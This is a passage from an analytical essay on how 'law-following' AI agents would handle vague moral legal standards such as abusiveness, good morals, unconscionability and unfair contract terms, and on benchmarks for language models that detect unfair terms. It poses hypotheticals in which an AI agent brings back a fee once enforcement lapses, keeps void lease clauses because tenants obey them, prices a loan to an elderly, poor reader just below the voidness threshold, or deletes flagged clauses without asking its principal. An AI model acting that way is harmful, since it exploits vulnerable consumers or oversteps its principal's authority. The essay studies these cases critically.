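The Bureau dropped all three in March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president. The CFPB's *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices; Rescission* (2021) concluded that the principles "do not actually deliver clarity". "Good faith" is vague, and officials had wide discretion to decide who had shown it. The Bureau also argued that bringing fewer abusiveness cases gives courts fewer chances to explain the standard. Both criticisms seem right. A standard that becomes clearer through precedents needs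 cases, though the companies in those cases face enforcement before the standard is clear.

In April 2023 the Bureau tried to clarify the term with a statement that summarised its cases and explained each element of the definition. The bank lobby BPI (2023) objected that the statement "raises as many questions as it answers" and failed to separate abuse from unfairness and deception. It argued that abusive conduct must be *more egregious* than either. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word but not its purpose in the statute, because the bans on unfair and deceptive conduct would already cover nearly all such conduct. According to a 2010 Senate report, the word was instead added to cover companies that unreasonably take advantage of consumers.

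In May 2025, during Trump's second presidency, the Bureau withdrew the 2023 statement along with dozens of other guidance documents. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, counts 67 in total. The Bureau's notice in the Federal Register (2025) explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The Bureau also claimed that many of its guidance documents had interpreted statutes in ways that their wording did not support, but it did not identify the 2023 statement as one of them. In *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty*, the lawyers Kolodziej and Chastain (2025) wrote that the withdrawal left companies more uncertain, including those that had complained about vagueness.

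The Bureau would have treated the bank with the $36 fee differently over these years, even though the fee and Congress's definition of "abusive" stayed the same. In 2020 the Bureau would probably have left the bank alone, because other customers gained more than the fee-payers lost. In 2023 the bank would have been a natural target. After May 2025 it would again have faced little risk of action by the Bureau.

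The law itself did not necessarily change each time. The 2020 and 2025 documents mainly concerned which cases the Bureau would bring, and it could decline to sue a company whose conduct was still illegal. Courts have also rejected arguments that the definition is too vague to enforce. The CFPB cites three such rulings. In the one against ITT, the judge found that the definition had "at least the minimal level of clarity" that the Constitution requires of economic regulation outside criminal law. A definition can meet that low standard and still leave a careful bank unsure about a particular fee. Open Banker compares abusiveness to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they hope or fear. The comparison seems exaggerated for a company that hides receipts under banknotes, but fair for the $36 fee.

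An AI henchman working for the bank would follow the Bureau's announcements and bring the fee back whenever the risk of a lawsuit fell. A law-following AI would have to treat the ban as equally binding in 2020, 2023 and 2025, whatever the Bureau was pursuing. It would also have to decide for itself what counts as an unreasonable advantage, with less official help than before the withdrawal.

### Who can still enforce the ban

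In the 2025 notice, the Bureau also said it was reducing its own enforcement to "only those areas statutorily required". It reasoned that other federal and state authorities did much of the same work, and mentioned the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. This argument is weaker when applied to abusive practices, because section 5 of the FTC Act does not mention them. If the FTC examined the $36 fee, it would have to apply the test that the fee passes.

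State attorneys general can do some of the enforcement that the Bureau does not. As the Federal Register notice acknowledges, they may sue under the federal act without waiting for the Bureau. Illinois relied on the ban in a case against Alta Colleges, and in 2014 a federal court rejected Alta's argument that the ban was too vague. The Bureau has withdrawn its 2022 interpretation of the states' enforcement powers, but the states keep those powers because they come from the statute.

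## Void, liable or forbidden: what the clauses do to conduct

Whether a moral clause forbids conduct or only denies it legal effect matters a great deal for a law-following AI. A state that sues a bank over an abusive fee can ask the court to impose a penalty, but a German borrower who relies on section 138 can only ask the court to treat his loan as void.

The table sorts the main clauses by what courts and regulators can do under them.

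| Clause | No enforcement | Damages | Prohibition with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good morals (Germany, section 138) | Whole contract normally void | No | No |
| Intentional immoral harm (Germany, section 826) | No | Yes | No |
| Unconscionable bargains (equity) | Court may set the bargain aside | Not usually | No |
| Unconscionability (US, section 2-302) | Court may refuse to enforce the contract or a clause | No | No |
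| Unconscionable conduct (Australia) | Court may rewrite the contract | Yes | Yes |
| Unfair terms (EU) | Term does not bind the consumer | Refund of what the consumer paid under the term | Orders to stop; fines in some cases |
| Unfair commercial practices (EU) | Left to contract law | Yes | Yes |
| Unfairness (US, section 5) | No | Refunds in some cases | Orders to stop; penalties mainly for breaking an order |
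| Abusiveness (US) | Court may cancel or change the contract | Yes | Yes |

### Why a void contract is not a punishment

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules about wills and contracts give people powers, and that nullity marks the limits of those powers. He was rejecting the view, held by some legal theorists, that every law is an order backed by a threat, so that the law threatens to void a will unless it is witnessed. Nullity is no more a penalty than failing to score is for a footballer who shoots wide. Hart tested the idea by imagining a rule without its consequence. A ban on theft would still forbid stealing if there were no punishment, but if unwitnessed wills were as valid as witnessed ones, there would be no rule requiring witnesses.

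Section 138 fits Hart's account less neatly than the law of wills does. Even if German courts enforced usurious loans, the usury paragraph would still describe conduct a decent lender should avoid. Nullity can also hurt a party as much as a fine. Katz and Zamir, in *Substituting Invalid Contract Terms*, distinguish three things a court can put in place of a void term. If an employment contract bars a chef from working for competitors for three years and the legal maximum is one year, the court could cut the ban to one year, replace it with a moderate six months, or free the chef entirely. German courts usually choose something like the last option when a price is immoral, as with the overpriced motorcycle.

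Still, a lender whose loan is void has failed to create a debt, which is different from breaking a duty. Hart's distinction concerns what the law requires of people, and it holds even when nullity costs them a lot of money.

German lawyers also disagree about how much becomes void. The usual view is that usury invalidates the transfer of property as well as the contract, because the Civil Code refers to benefits that the usurer has someone "promise or grant" him. Zimmermann (1985), in *Sittenwidrigkeit und Abstraktion*, traces these words to a criminal statute of 1880. Its drafters added "grant" to catch lenders who took their excessive profit at once, without an earlier promise, and a parliamentary commission later copied the phrase into the Civil Code without discussing it. Zimmermann concludes that only the agreement is void. He argues that handing over money is morally neutral in itself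 and becomes objectionable only because of its purpose. If he is right, the widow no longer owns her house and has only a claim to get it back. This matters if the dealer goes bankrupt, because an owner can take her property out of the bankruptcy, while someone with only a claim must share what is left with his other creditors.

### Rules for the public and rules for judges

In 1984, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen developed another way to describe the difference, which Jeremy Bentham's writings suggest. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) quotes Dan-Cohen's definitions. *Conduct rules* address the public and guide its behaviour, while *decision rules* address the officials who apply the conduct rules. Dan-Cohen imagined the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms. The public would hear "do not steal", and only the judges would hear that they should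 excuse someone who stole because of a death threat.

Germany's section 138 seems addressed to judges, since it states that an immoral transaction is void but does not forbid anyone from proposing one. Australia's section 21 seems addressed to the public, because it states that a person must not act unconscionably. In practice, each audience also learns what the other is told. German lenders, for example, know what courts do with usurious loans.

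Under O'Keefe and colleagues' definition, an agent breaks the law only if it violates a legal duty. Section 138 by itself imposes no duty, so an agent does not break the law merely by offering a contract that the section makes void. The Supreme Court of Kansas took a similar view in 1916, in a case about a railway whose shipping contracts excluded liability for its own negligence. The court held such provisions void but added that it was not necessarily against public policy for the railway to insert them. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, cites this decision and finds that American contract law still has no general penalty for using an unenforceable term.

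But the same act may break another law. Germany still has a criminal offence of usury, whose elements closely resemble those of the usury paragraph, so the most deliberate kind of exploitation is forbidden and the resulting contract is void. An agent that tells a tenant a clause is binding, knowing it is void, may be committing fraud. A law-following AI therefore has to check what other laws apply before it treats a contract as merely void.

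### Reasons not to forbid

Judges can refuse to enforce an immoral contract without punishing anybody. In *Holman v Johnson* (1775), the English judge Lord Mansfield explained that no court will help someone whose claim rests on an immoral or illegal act. Suppose a man promises an actress €5,000 to pose as his fiancée at his dying father's bedside, and then refuses to pay. A judge who finds the arrangement disgraceful can decline to order payment without deciding whether the state should stop people from deceiving their fathers, and the police need not look for similar arrangements.

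Another reason is that "good morals" would be too vague to define a crime well, and Germany's Basic Law permits punishment only if a law defined the offence before the act. The danger was clear in 1935, when the Nazi government let criminal courts punish acts that no statute covered if they deserved punishment according to "healthy popular sentiment". A defendant could lose his liberty through a bad ruling under that provision, which is a more serious harm than the coffee merchant suffered when a bad ruling under section 138 left him without the protection of his contract.

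This argument is strong for prison sentences but weaker for fines on companies. Optus could take legal advice, and no one went to prison when it was penalised A$100 million. The Australian and European legislators who attached penalties to open standards evidently thought businesses could handle the uncertainty.

### Void terms that people obey

Making a clause void protects people only if they know it is void. In *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017), Meirav Furth-Matzkin compared 70 leases from the Boston area with Massachusetts law and found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of them (73 per cent). Her earlier draft, *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable and Misleading Clauses in Consumer Contracts*, also counted misleading clauses, and only one lease had neither kind.

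Seventy leases is a small sample, but a much larger study had a similar result. Hoffman and Strezhnev (2022), in *Leases as Forms*, analysed about 170,000 leases that landlords had filed in Philadelphia eviction cases. According to Wilf-Townsend, more than half of the leases not covered by subsidised-housing rules had an unenforceable term. Leases that end in eviction proceedings may be harsher than others, so the share among all leases could be lower.

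A void clause would do little harm if tenants ignored it. Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested whether they do. She asked 397 people in Massachusetts to imagine renting a flat in Boston, and gave each one of three leases to sign. One lease acknowledged the landlord's liability for damage caused by his negligence, another disclaimed it, and the third did not mention it. The participants then read that the roof had leaked two months after they complained about it, and that rain had ruined their television. A repair would cost $200. Under Massachusetts law the landlord has to pay, and a clause that says otherwise is void.

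Of those whose lease acknowledged liability, 2 per cent said they would simply bear the cost themselves. The figure was 16 per cent with the silent lease and 23 per cent with the void disclaimer. The comparison with the silent lease is the fairer one, because a landlord who removed the void clause would not have to put a helpful one in its place. That leaves an effect of 7 percentage points, which is modest. But the clause costs nothing to print. A large landlord who owed 500 tenants $200 each in a year would save:

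500 × 7 per cent × $200 = $7,000

In another experiment, Furth-Matzkin offered 105 people a bonus for working out whether the landlord had to pay, and let them search the web. Of those with the silent lease, 72 per cent answered correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those with the void clause. The void clause also made people less likely to search (57 per cent did, compared with 91 per cent of those with the silent lease). Of those with the void clause who did search, only about half answered correctly.

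The leaks were imaginary, and people may be more stubborn when their own belongings are damaged. The groups in the second experiment were also small. But evidence from actual jobs suggests that the problem is real. Wilf-Townsend describes a survey of more than 11,000 American workers about noncompete clauses, which restrict workers from joining a competitor. About 40 per cent of workers with such a clause said it had been a factor when they turned down a competitor's offer, and the share was roughly the same in states where courts do not enforce the clauses. He also reports that some businesses keep using a liability waiver after a court has held it unenforceable.

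An AI agent that drafts contracts could make this worse without breaching a duty. If it is told to reduce a landlord's costs, and it learns from past disputes that tenants complain less when their lease contains a certain clause, it will keep the clause whether or not a judge would enforce it. An agent working for the tenant might help by explaining the law. In a third experiment, Furth-Matzkin gave some participants a clear statement of the law, which significantly reduced the effect of the void clause.

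### How a void term becomes a forbidden one

Several legal systems also have ways to prohibit businesses from using void terms. In Germany, consumer associations can sue a business that uses void standard terms and obtain an injunction. If the business uses the terms again, a court can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach. The first use still carries no fine under this procedure, so a business can try doubtful terms without risking one.

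Australia has closed most of that opening. Since 9 November 2023, a business breaks the law if it makes a standard-form contract with a consumer or small business that contains an unfair term it proposed, or if it later applies or relies on that term. Each unfair term is a separate breach, and the maximum penalties are in the same range as those for unconscionable conduct. Unfair terms are still void, but a law-following AI now has a duty to keep them out of the contract.

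In the United States, Wilf-Townsend suggests using state statutes on unfair and deceptive practices against void terms, since such terms misinform people about their rights. He also proposes a general penalty for *clearly* unenforceable terms in mass contracts. The company already has lawyers and can spread the cost of their advice over thousands of contracts, whereas each customer would have to pay for advice about one. This is a convincing argument for penalising the Boston disclaimer, which a statute plainly makes void. It is weaker for terms that become void only after a judge weighs them against conscience or good faith, because such terms are seldom clearly unenforceable beforehand.

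### One loan under every test

A hypothetical loan illustrates the differences. A 78-year-old man who reads poorly needs to borrow 10,000 euros or dollars for a new roof, repayable with interest after a year. Other lenders would charge him 12 per cent. A finance company's AI agent knows his age and can tell from his messages that he struggles with written text. It does not lie to him, and it offers him the loan at 26 per cent.

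Interest at the market rate: 10,000 × 12 per cent = 1,200

Interest at the agent's rate: 10,000 × 26 per cent = 2,600

The rate is 14 percentage points above the market rate, or 117 per cent higher. If the agent offered 20 per cent instead, the borrower would pay 2,000, and the rate would be 8 percentage points above the market rate, or 67 per cent higher. Assume that no special credit statute, such as a cap on interest or a duty to check whether the borrower can repay, already decides the case.

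| Law | At 26 per cent | At 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Good morals (Germany) | Almost certainly void; he owes no interest | Probably valid |
| Intentional immoral harm (Germany) | Damages only if the company intended the harm; uncertain | Damages unlikely |
| Unfair terms (EU) | Rate exempt from review if the wording is plain | Same |
| Unfair commercial practices (EU) | Forbidden if the agent used his difficulty to influence him; otherwise uncertain | Same |
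| Unconscionable bargains (England) | Court may set the loan aside; uncertain | Probably valid |
| Unconscionable conduct (Australia) | Probably forbidden, with a possible penalty; court may undo the loan | Uncertain |
| Unconscionability (US) | Court may refuse to enforce the rate; uncertain | Probably enforceable |
| Unfairness (US) | Forbidden if he could not reasonably avoid the cost and no greater benefit offsets it; uncertain | Same test, smaller injury |
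| Abusiveness (US) | Probably forbidden if he misunderstood the cost and the agent exploited this | Forbidden on the same condition, but harder to prove |

The answer is clearest in German law. With a market rate of 12 per cent, the two thresholds, double the market rate and 12 points above it, are both 24 per cent. The loan at 26 per cent exceeds this, so the presumption against the lender applies. The man keeps the 10,000 euros for the agreed year and then repays it without interest. At 20 per cent, the contract would have to contain other serious burdens for it to be void, and the company would probably collect its 2,000 euros. An agent instructed only to earn as much as it could from valid contracts would therefore offer him about 23.9 per cent.

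If someone at the company had deliberately exploited his poor judgement, the 26 per cent loan might also be criminal usury. If no employee had seen his messages, there might be no human offender, but an AI that held itself to a human lender's duties would still have to refuse the loan.

The Australian, American and European bans set no interest rate above which a loan is forbidden. Whether a loan is permitted depends much more on what the agent noticed and how it sold the loan. If it read the terms aloud, told him that other lenders charged about 12 per cent, and suggested that he ask his daughter before deciding, even the loan at 26 per cent might be permitted in Australia, though few people would take it after hearing all that. If it sent him eleven pages of small print and a button marked "Get my money", the loan at 20 per cent would risk being forbidden too. Judges might well disagree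 with one another, as they did in *Kobelt*.

As well as the equitable doctrine, England has a general clause for credit in the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court reduce what a borrower owes if his relationship with the lender is unfair to him. This might help him more than equity would, since he would not have to prove that the lender's conduct was unconscionable, but the Act does not define "unfair" by an interest rate either.

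### Conduct that no clause covers

Exploitation that stays below a threshold is one kind of conduct that often escapes these clauses. The borrower with the loan at 20 per cent pays 800 euros more than a fair lender would charge, but the German good-morals clause probably doesn't void the loan.

The bans in Australia, the EU and the United States apply to businesses, so they do not cover much of what people do outside trade, such as a nephew flattering his aunt into lending him her savings. Equity or section 138 may still help her if he took advantage of a weakness. No such clause covers the man who broke his promise about his dying friend's dog, because he made no bargain and the friend lost nothing that a court could give back.

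Betrayal and cruelty usually fall outside these clauses for the same reason. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant to end a twenty-year friendship by text on the day the friend loses his job, because the friend is no longer useful. Or suppose a woman asks hers to write the most wounding possible reply to her sister, who missed their mother's death by an hour. An assistant can write either message without lying or threatening anyone. Section 826 extends to harm outside trade, but courts are unlikely to apply it to an ordinary family quarrel.

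Harm can also be spread too thinly for these clauses to cover. A diner's agent might reserve tables at twelve restaurants every evening and cancel eleven of them just before the free cancellation period ends. Each restaurant loses perhaps one booking a week. If 50,000 people used such agents, some restaurants might close, even though every cancellation followed the rules. The FTC can add up small injuries, as it did for Orkin's customers, but section 45(n) protects consumers from harmful practices, and here consumers are causing the harm.

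### Reading the norm behind the rule

Boeglin suggests that where the law gives no express answer, an AI could address some of this conduct by inferring the conduct rule that a decision rule serves. His example is the ban on sexualised images of people under eighteen. Courts need an exact age, but there is negligible moral difference between a person one day under eighteen and a person one day over. An AI could infer from the ban that making such images of very young people is wrong, and decline to make them of someone who has just turned eighteen.

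The same reasoning applies well to the loan. A court needs a figure such as 24 per cent to decide thousands of cases consistently. But the norm behind the figure is presumably that lenders should not use a borrower's weakness to overcharge him, and charging 20 per cent also breaches that norm. An agent that followed this norm would offer the man about 12 per cent, or at least tell him he could get that rate elsewhere.

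Inferring disapproval from nullity is safer for moral clauses than for other rules that make an act void. A will with too few witnesses is void, but the person who wrote it did nothing wrong. Section 138 explicitly makes transactions void because they are immoral, so an agent that infers disapproval from it is relying on the text.

It is harder to infer how far the disapproval extends, because the figure doesn't show why the BGH drew its line there and not at 50 per cent above the market rate. The gap between 12 and 24 per cent may exist because courts find smaller excesses hard to judge, in which case the agent should avoid them. Or it may exist because people should be free to make moderately bad bargains, and lenders free to offer them. In that case the law deliberately permits the 20 per cent loan, and an agent that refuses it replaces the law's judgement with its own.

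Boeglin wants developers to use law as a "coach" that provides models of good conduct, as well as an umpire that calls fouls. Where the law gives no answer, he suggests the AI could either follow an ethical theory or defer to the person it works for. In the loan case, deferring to the finance company would probably produce the higher rate.

He also suggests that AI systems concentrate on laws that carry meaningful sanctions and that officials regularly enforce, so that hundreds of thousands of legal provisions don't paralyse them. A clause that only makes contracts void would rank low by that test. An agent that followed this advice strictly would pay little attention to section 138, even though the norm behind it is what would protect the borrower.

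A developer can resolve the conflict by instructing the agent to follow the inferred norm anyway. This would narrow the lawful-harm gap for borrowers, tenants and sellers like the widow, but it would not help the friend who lost his job, because there is no decision rule about friendship for the agent to read. It also weakens the argument from legitimacy, because the developer would be deciding that a loan at 20 per cent should be refused, even though Parliament enacted the good-morals clause and the courts chose the figure.

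## How well language models detect unfair contract terms

A law-following AI that drafts consumer contracts in Australia has to leave out unfair terms, so it must be able to recognise them. Researchers have tested computer programs on this task since at least 2017. Nearly all of these studies use the terms of service of online platforms and apply the EU's standard of good faith and significant imbalance. Researchers have studied the standards of good morals and conscience much less.

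A program receives a clause, usually a single sentence, and returns a label such as "potentially unfair", often with a category. For "We may change our prices at any time without notice", the right answer would be "potentially unfair", with the category "unilateral change".

### The CLAUDETTE contracts

Much of this research relies on one collection of contracts. For *CLAUDETTE*, Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) divided the terms of service of 50 platforms, including Airbnb, Facebook and Netflix, into 12,011 sentences and labelled 1,032 of them as containing a potentially unfair clause. Four of the eight categories cover clauses that limit the provider's liability or let it change the service, end the contract or remove a user's content. The other four cover clauses that impose arbitration, a foreign court or a foreign law, or bind people merely because they use the service.

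The three labels were "clearly fair", "potentially unfair" and "clearly unfair". A clause that sends consumers to a court in another country counted as clearly unfair, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on such clauses. Every clause on unilateral change counted as potentially unfair, because the court had not yet ruled on one. A termination clause counted as potentially unfair if it listed the provider's reasons for closing accounts, and as clearly unfair if it let the provider close them for any reason or none.

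According to the peer-reviewed version by Lippi, Pałka and colleagues (2019), three people labelled the contracts and jointly wrote the guidelines. They revised the labels several times, partly after looking at the mistakes of early programs. Because they had worked so closely, they labelled ten more contracts to test how well they agreed. But agreement between people who follow the same guidelines mainly shows that the guidelines are clear, and a court might still reject them.

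In *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020), Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues doubled the collection to 100 contracts and focused on the five hardest categories. Four legal experts flagged 2,346 of 21,063 sentences, about one in nine. They also listed the possible reasons for each kind of label, for instance that a clause lets the provider end the contract but doesn't state the grounds. A program that could consult these reasons did at least as well as the others tested, and it could show a consumer why it flagged a clause.

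### How researchers score the programs

Suppose a contract has 100 clauses and the experts labelled 10 of them unfair. A program flags 12 clauses, and 8 of those are among the experts' 10. *Precision* is the share of the program's flags that match the experts' labels, here 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. *Recall* is the share of the experts' unfair clauses that the program found, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. *F1* combines the two in a kind of average that is low if either of them is low:

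2 × 67 × 80 ÷ (67 + 80) = 73 per cent

A program that flagged every clause would have perfect recall but only 10 per cent precision, giving an F1 of about 18 per cent.

The best program that Lippi and colleagues tested in 2018 combined the votes of five simpler ones and reached an F1 of 81 per cent. Programs that mostly counted words and short phrases did slightly better than neural networks, perhaps because they had few examples to learn from. Some of the word pairs that best signalled an unfair clause were "sole discretion", "any time" and "reserves the". A program can evidently detect many unfair clauses by learning how lawyers phrase them.

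### Fine-tuning against prompting

*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) used the same 50 contracts to compare *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing language model further on labelled examples, with *prompting*, which means only giving the model instructions. The instructions here listed the kinds of clause to treat as unfair. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

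| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Fine-tuned | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| SaulLM-7B | Partly fine-tuned | 73.6 | 97.5 | 83.9 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Partly fine-tuned | 89.1 | 52.5 | 66.1 |
| o3-mini | Prompted | 42.7 | 91.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 29.3 | 89.3 | 44.1 |

BERT and DistilBERT are small, old models, and SaulLM is a larger one trained on legal documents. Juttu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning works best and that prompted models find most unfair clauses but flag far too many fair ones.

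The gap between the fine-tuned and prompted models is probably much smaller than it appears in the table. For fine-tuning, the researchers built a balanced set in which half of the clauses were unfair. They write that they used the same test for the prompted models, but those models' scores are consistent with each other only if about 11 per cent of the clauses were unfair, as in the original contracts. Precision falls sharply when fewer clauses are unfair, because a model has more fair clauses to flag by mistake.

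The scores imply that the prompted models saw about 942 clauses, 103 of them unfair. On the balanced set, BERT found 89 per cent of the unfair clauses and wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of the fair ones. At the same rates it would have flagged 92 of the 103 unfair clauses and another 92 of the 839 fair ones. Its precision would fall to 50 per cent:

2 × 50 × 89 ÷ (50 + 89) = 64 per cent

BERT would then lead o3-mini by about 6 points instead of 31. OpenAI has also replaced the models BERT was compared with, so their low precision is weak evidence about its current models.

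Juttu and colleagues then ran BERT on only 937 clauses from a collection of text gathered from thousands of websites. BERT flagged 188 of them, or 20 per cent. The researchers present this as evidence that the method works on ordinary web pages, but they report no human check of the flags. BERT would flag about the same share if 11 per cent of the clauses were unfair and half the flags were false alarms.

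Even a program with many false alarms can save a lawyer time. The contracts in the CLAUDETTE collection have about 188 sentences each, excluding fragments. At o3-mini's rates, a lawyer would read 44 flagged sentences per contract instead of all 188. About 19 of the 44 would match the experts' labels and 25 would not, and the program would miss about 2 sentences that the experts had labelled. But an agent that deleted all 44 without asking anyone would remove many terms that its principal was entitled to use.

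### Newer models and the text of the directive

Some recent studies test related skills. *ContractEval* (2025) compares how well 19 models find passages in commercial contracts that fall under 41 categories of risk, but it doesn't test whether they can judge fairness. In *Terminators*, Mridul, Kang and Seneviratne (2025) asked GPT-4o to list the individual obligations and rights in OpenAI's terms. It missed some when given the whole document and found more when given one paragraph at a time. But fairness is hard to judge one paragraph at a time, because a clause's effect often depends on the rest of the contract.

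Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to their models. The study asked nine models to turn ten EU provisions, including article 3 of the directive on unfair terms, into decision trees. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to a legal result. Software then searched for combinations of answers on which two trees gave different results. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models, turned some of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could assess.

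In one story, a gym manager makes up a clause during a sign-up meeting that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer cannot influence the clause, and the gym cannot prove that anyone negotiated it. The trees by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 classified the term as unfair, while Kimi K2.5's did not. Kimi's tree treated a term as not negotiated only if the gym had both drafted it in advance and failed to prove negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair call this an error, because the rule on proof protects consumers and is not an extra condition they must meet.

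The trees by GLM and Kimi also shared a mistake. Both defined a term that nobody negotiated as one drafted in advance, although the directive gives advance drafting as only one case. Vernie and Grabmair noticed this only by reading the trees, because comparing two trees cannot reveal a mistake that both contain.

The models had only the text of article 3, and might do better with the preamble and court decisions. But these errors concern individual negotiation, which is the most rule-like part of the article. A decision tree can include the question of whether a term is contrary to good faith, but someone still has to decide whether it is.

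### What the AI companies put in their own contracts

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two human annotators answered 59 questions about each service's terms, with instructions to record facts instead of opinions. Their answers still differed in 86 cases, which they resolved with an experienced colleague.

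All six companies promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. None described the service's specific features or gave any assurance about its accuracy or performance, even to paying customers. Users alone were responsible for making sure the output met the provider's rules, and could lose their accounts if it didn't, although they had no control over how the model worked.

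Pandit and colleagues argue that these terms are probably not in good faith and are imbalanced, which makes them potentially unfair under EU law. Anyone following the CLAUDETTE guidelines would automatically flag the clauses that let the provider change the service. A judge would have to ask, as in *Aziz*, whether a fair provider could assume that customers would accept the terms in individual negotiations. People who use a chatbot for free might well accept that nobody guarantees its answers, but someone who pays €20 a month for a particular feature would be less likely to agree that the provider can remove it at any time. The argument that the terms on output are unfair seems stronger, because few people would knowingly take sole responsibility for text they cannot control.

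### Labels are not judgments

Lippi and colleagues wrote that only a ruling by a competent institution can make a clause's unfairness certain, and that a clause they flagged "may eventually turn out to be judged fair". They divided the work of challenging unfair terms into choosing contracts, searching them for suspicious clauses, assessing those clauses legally and preparing the case, and they wanted to automate only the search.

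Later researchers removed some of this caution. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) merges "potentially unfair" and "clearly unfair" into one positive label, so a program gets the same credit for flagging a clause that courts have condemned as for flagging one that experts merely suspect. *LegalBench* (2023), a widely used set of legal tests for language models, keeps the eight categories and tests whether a model can identify which of them, if any, a clause belongs to. The page for this test, Hazy Research's *unfair_tos*, lists the type of legal reasoning as "interpretation". But a model can get full marks for a clause on unilateral change by identifying that it lets the provider change something, without assessing whether the change would be fair.

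A sentence read alone can also mislead. Dropbox's terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco, and the experts labelled that sentence clearly unfair. The next paragraph exempted people in countries whose laws let consumers sue at home, including EU member states, and the experts labelled it clearly fair. Under the two provisions together, a consumer in Lyon could still sue at home, but a program given only the first sentence would be correct, according to the labels, to flag it as unfair.

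Suppose two companies use the sentence "We may close your account at any time." One runs a free website for comparing hotel prices, so a customer who loses her account can switch to another site right away. The other sells electronic books that customers can read only through their accounts, so a customer who has spent €900 on books would lose access to them. The sentence gets the same label in both contracts, but a court that considers the circumstances could easily uphold it in the first and strike it down in the second.

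National law causes another problem, because a judge compares a term with the rules that would apply without it. *A Corpus for Multilingual Analysis of Online Terms of Service* (Drazewski, Galassi and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 labelled documents in each of four languages, which helps researchers test programs outside English. But a Polish translation of a clause does not include the rules that Polish law would apply if the clause were missing.

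The labels fit better when a consumer organisation challenges a standard term in general, because the court then has no particular customer to consider and relies more on the wording. Even then, the court has to decide whether the imbalance is contrary to good faith, and the label shows only that experts thought a good argument was available.

### Predicting real rulings

None of these studies tests whether a model can predict how a court will rule on an unfair term, and such research also seems scarce for good morals and unconscionability. Researchers have tried to predict decisions in other areas of law, such as those of the European Court of Human Rights.

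Poland probably has the best material for testing models on unfair terms. *Abusive clauses*, a page by the Polish consumer authority UOKiK, explains that a specialised court used to decide whether standard terms were illegal, and that clauses it condemned in final judgments went into a public register. Since April 2016 the authority's president has made these decisions instead. *PAC* is a data set of Polish clauses for a program to classify as abusive or not. PAC's makers worked with the authority, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the data set to study how the wording of a question affects a model's answers. PAC's labels may therefore be closer to official decisions than CLAUDETTE's, but the program is still given only the clause.

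A proper test needs clauses that courts have upheld as well as clauses they have condemned, because a program that always answered "illegal" would score perfectly on a register of condemned clauses. It also needs the rest of each contract, the parties' circumstances and the national rules in force at the time. The judgments would have to be published after the model's training, since otherwise the model might reproduce the result from its training data. These cases would still be unusual, because businesses tend to drop terms they don't expect a court to uphold, or settle disputes about them.

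## What vague moral standards cost in predictability, for people and for AI

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law suits AI partly because it is more precise than morality and disagreements about it are easier to resolve, since courts can settle them. Both points hold for the law on theft. Courts can also settle disagreements about a clause on conscience or good morals, but such a clause has little of that precision.

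Courts also resolve disputes about such clauses late. By the time the High Court of Australia decided whether Kobelt's book-up credit was unconscionable, he had been offering it for years. The judges split four to three, so a shopkeeper who had asked all seven beforehand would have got conflicting answers. An AI agent faces the same uncertainty whenever it makes a kind of offer that no court has considered.

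### Is the moral answer already law?

Suppose an Australian company sells subscriptions to a chatbot that imitates the customer's dead parent. Its AI agent notices that hardly anyone cancels around the anniversary of the death, and proposes to raise the monthly fee from A$15 to A$45 that week, with clear notice. No court has ruled on anything similar. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids unconscionable conduct, but legal philosophers would disagree about whether it already determines if the increase is lawful.

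Joseph Raz held that we can identify the law from social facts alone, such as what a parliament enacted or a court decided. He argued that people can't use the law as a guide if they first have to answer the moral question it was meant to settle. On his view, a clause about conscience directs judges to moral reasons without making those reasons law. Similarly, a German judge may have to apply French law to a contract signed in Lyon without French law becoming German law. If he is right, there is no legal answer about the anniversary fee until a court gives one.

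*Inclusive legal positivists* agree with Raz that law rests on social facts, but think that a legal system can make morality part of its law if its officials accept this. H. L. A. Hart took this position late in life. On this view, if the fee is in fact unconscionable, section 21 already forbids it, and a court that allowed it would be mistaken about the law. Ronald Dworkin rejected positivism. He thought that finding out what the law is always involves some moral reasoning, because the law includes the principles that best justify a community's statutes and past decisions.

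What an AI agent should do depends on which of these theories is right. On Raz's view, an agent checking whether the fee is legal can only report that the law leaves the question open and predict what a court would decide. (Section 21 addresses traders as well as judges, so Raz could perhaps accept that it directs the company to moral reasons too.) On the other two views, the agent should reason morally and treat its prediction as evidence. Dworkin would have it ask which principle best explains cases such as *Amadio* and *Stubbings*, and whether that principle covers grieving customers who fully understand the price.

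The two methods will usually agree, since judges also think about what is right. They give different answers when the agent expects a court to be wrong. An agent that correctly predicted the Hamburg court in 1935 would have treated the coffee merchant's contract as void, while one that reasoned morally might have concluded that the judges were misreading the Civil Code and kept to the contract.

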